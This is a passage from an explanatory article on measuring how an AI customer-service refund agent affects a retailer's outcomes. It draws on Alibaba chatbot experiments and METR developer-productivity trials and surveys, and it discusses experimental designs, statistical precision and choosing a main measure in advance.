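| Chatbot with transfer to a person when needed | People alone | +11.5% (weak evidence) |
| Interpreting search queries | Basic translation | +2.9% |
| Product descriptions | Existing descriptions, or none | +2.1% |
| Marketing messages | Messages written by staff | No detectable change |
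| Titles of advertisements | Sellers' own titles | No detectable change |

The 16.3% is the effect of offering customers an answer where they previously got none. The second row is more relevant to a retailer whose employees already answer such questions. Even the 16.3% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 28%.

The gains came mostly from more customers buying something, while the average purchase stayed about the same size. Product returns and customer ratings did not get worse, so there is no sign that the AI led people to make purchases they regretted. The researchers expect spillovers between customers to be small, because buyers in the treated groups made up less than 3% of the site's active shoppers.

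Effects on sales are hard to estimate precisely, because few people buy and the amounts vary widely. The marketing experiment had 13.7 million customers, yet its result is compatible with anything from a 5% fall to an 8% rise. If the retailer's customers varied as much as those in the chatbot experiment, a month with 10,000 customers would give a margin of error of about 24% either way. One month's sales are therefore unlikely to show whether the refund agent drives customers away.

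### How fast developers felt and how fast they were

Asking employees how much time AI saves them is easy, but their answers can be badly wrong. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks on software they knew well, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one.

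The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%. They defined each task before the coin flip, so writing longer programs or splitting one job into several couldn't improve AI's result.

The slowdown result is dated because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that AI cut task time by 18% for the original developers and by 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals for the change in task time, −38% to +9% and −15% to +9% respectively, both include zero.

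METR considers even these figures unreliable and thinks the true gains were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, so the trial missed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to count. Lower pay than in the first trial may also have put people off.

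The retailer could have a similar problem if employees came to rely on an assistant and kept their hardest cases out of a test. Assigning cases before employees see them would prevent this.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026 about how AI affected their work. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Both can be true if, for example, a researcher uses AI to quickly build a chart of little value. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap, reported the smallest gains in value.

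*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that newer coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding. A company that measured only completion time would miss the harm to understanding.

### What each design can show

| Design | What it can show | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of customers | Effect of sending a customer to the agent | Misses changes that affect both groups, such as shorter queues |
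| Random assignment of workers or teams | Effect on all of their work, including cases the agent never handles | Few workers, so the result is imprecise |
| Staggered introduction | Effect during a rollout that reaches everyone | The keenest teams go first, or something else changes on the same date |
| Difference-in-differences without random assignment | Effect of a change that has already happened | The groups would have developed differently anyway |
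| Matching similar cases | Which kinds of case deserve a proper test | Important differences are missing from the records |
| Asking employees | What they believe and where they find the tool useful | They misjudge their own speed |

For the refund agent, the retailer should start by randomly assigning customers, since its software already routes each conversation. It should randomly assign teams if it wants to know whether the agent also helps employees with their other work.

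Repeat contacts still take weeks to come in, and the retailer shouldn't stop the test on the first day the agent appears to be ahead. Checking every day and stopping at the first good result makes the retailer much more likely to mistake a chance difference for a real one.

### When the measures disagree

Different measures will often give conflicting results. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, while a single study typically used five. If an agent changes nothing and a company tests five independent measures at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one appears significant is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. A company that chooses its measure after seeing the results may therefore be able to report a success even if the agent had no effect.

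The retailer should therefore choose its main measure before the test. For the refund agent, this could be the full cost per case, including failures. The retailer can then set limits on other measures, such as keeping the agent only if the test rules out a rise of more than two points in repeat contacts. Alibaba's assistant would meet that condition on average. The company's agent would not meet it in eligible chats, because the data are consistent with a rise of up to five points, even though the paper found no significant change.

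If chats get shorter and ratings fall while repeat contacts stay the same, as happened on Taobao, the agent may be solving problems in a way customers dislike. The retailer should first check who answered the survey and read some of the badly rated chats. It could then test a different style, or an easier way to reach a person, against the current version. If ratings stay low, it has to find out whether those customers buy less over the following months, because saving a few minutes may not be worth losing them.

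If ratings and repeat contacts both rise, the retailer should trust the repeat contacts. The customer with the cracked grinder might have given the agent five stars for its quick, friendly answer a week before she called about the missing $45.

The retailer should also keep a control group after the launch. Alibaba gave both tools to all workers the day after each experiment ended, so neither experiment measured what happened after customers and employees got used to them. If the retailer kept sending a random 5% of customers straight to employees, the control group would grow by 500 customers a month. After a year, the retailer could measure the difference in repeat contacts to within about 0.8 percentage points, although the result would be an average over several versions of the agent.
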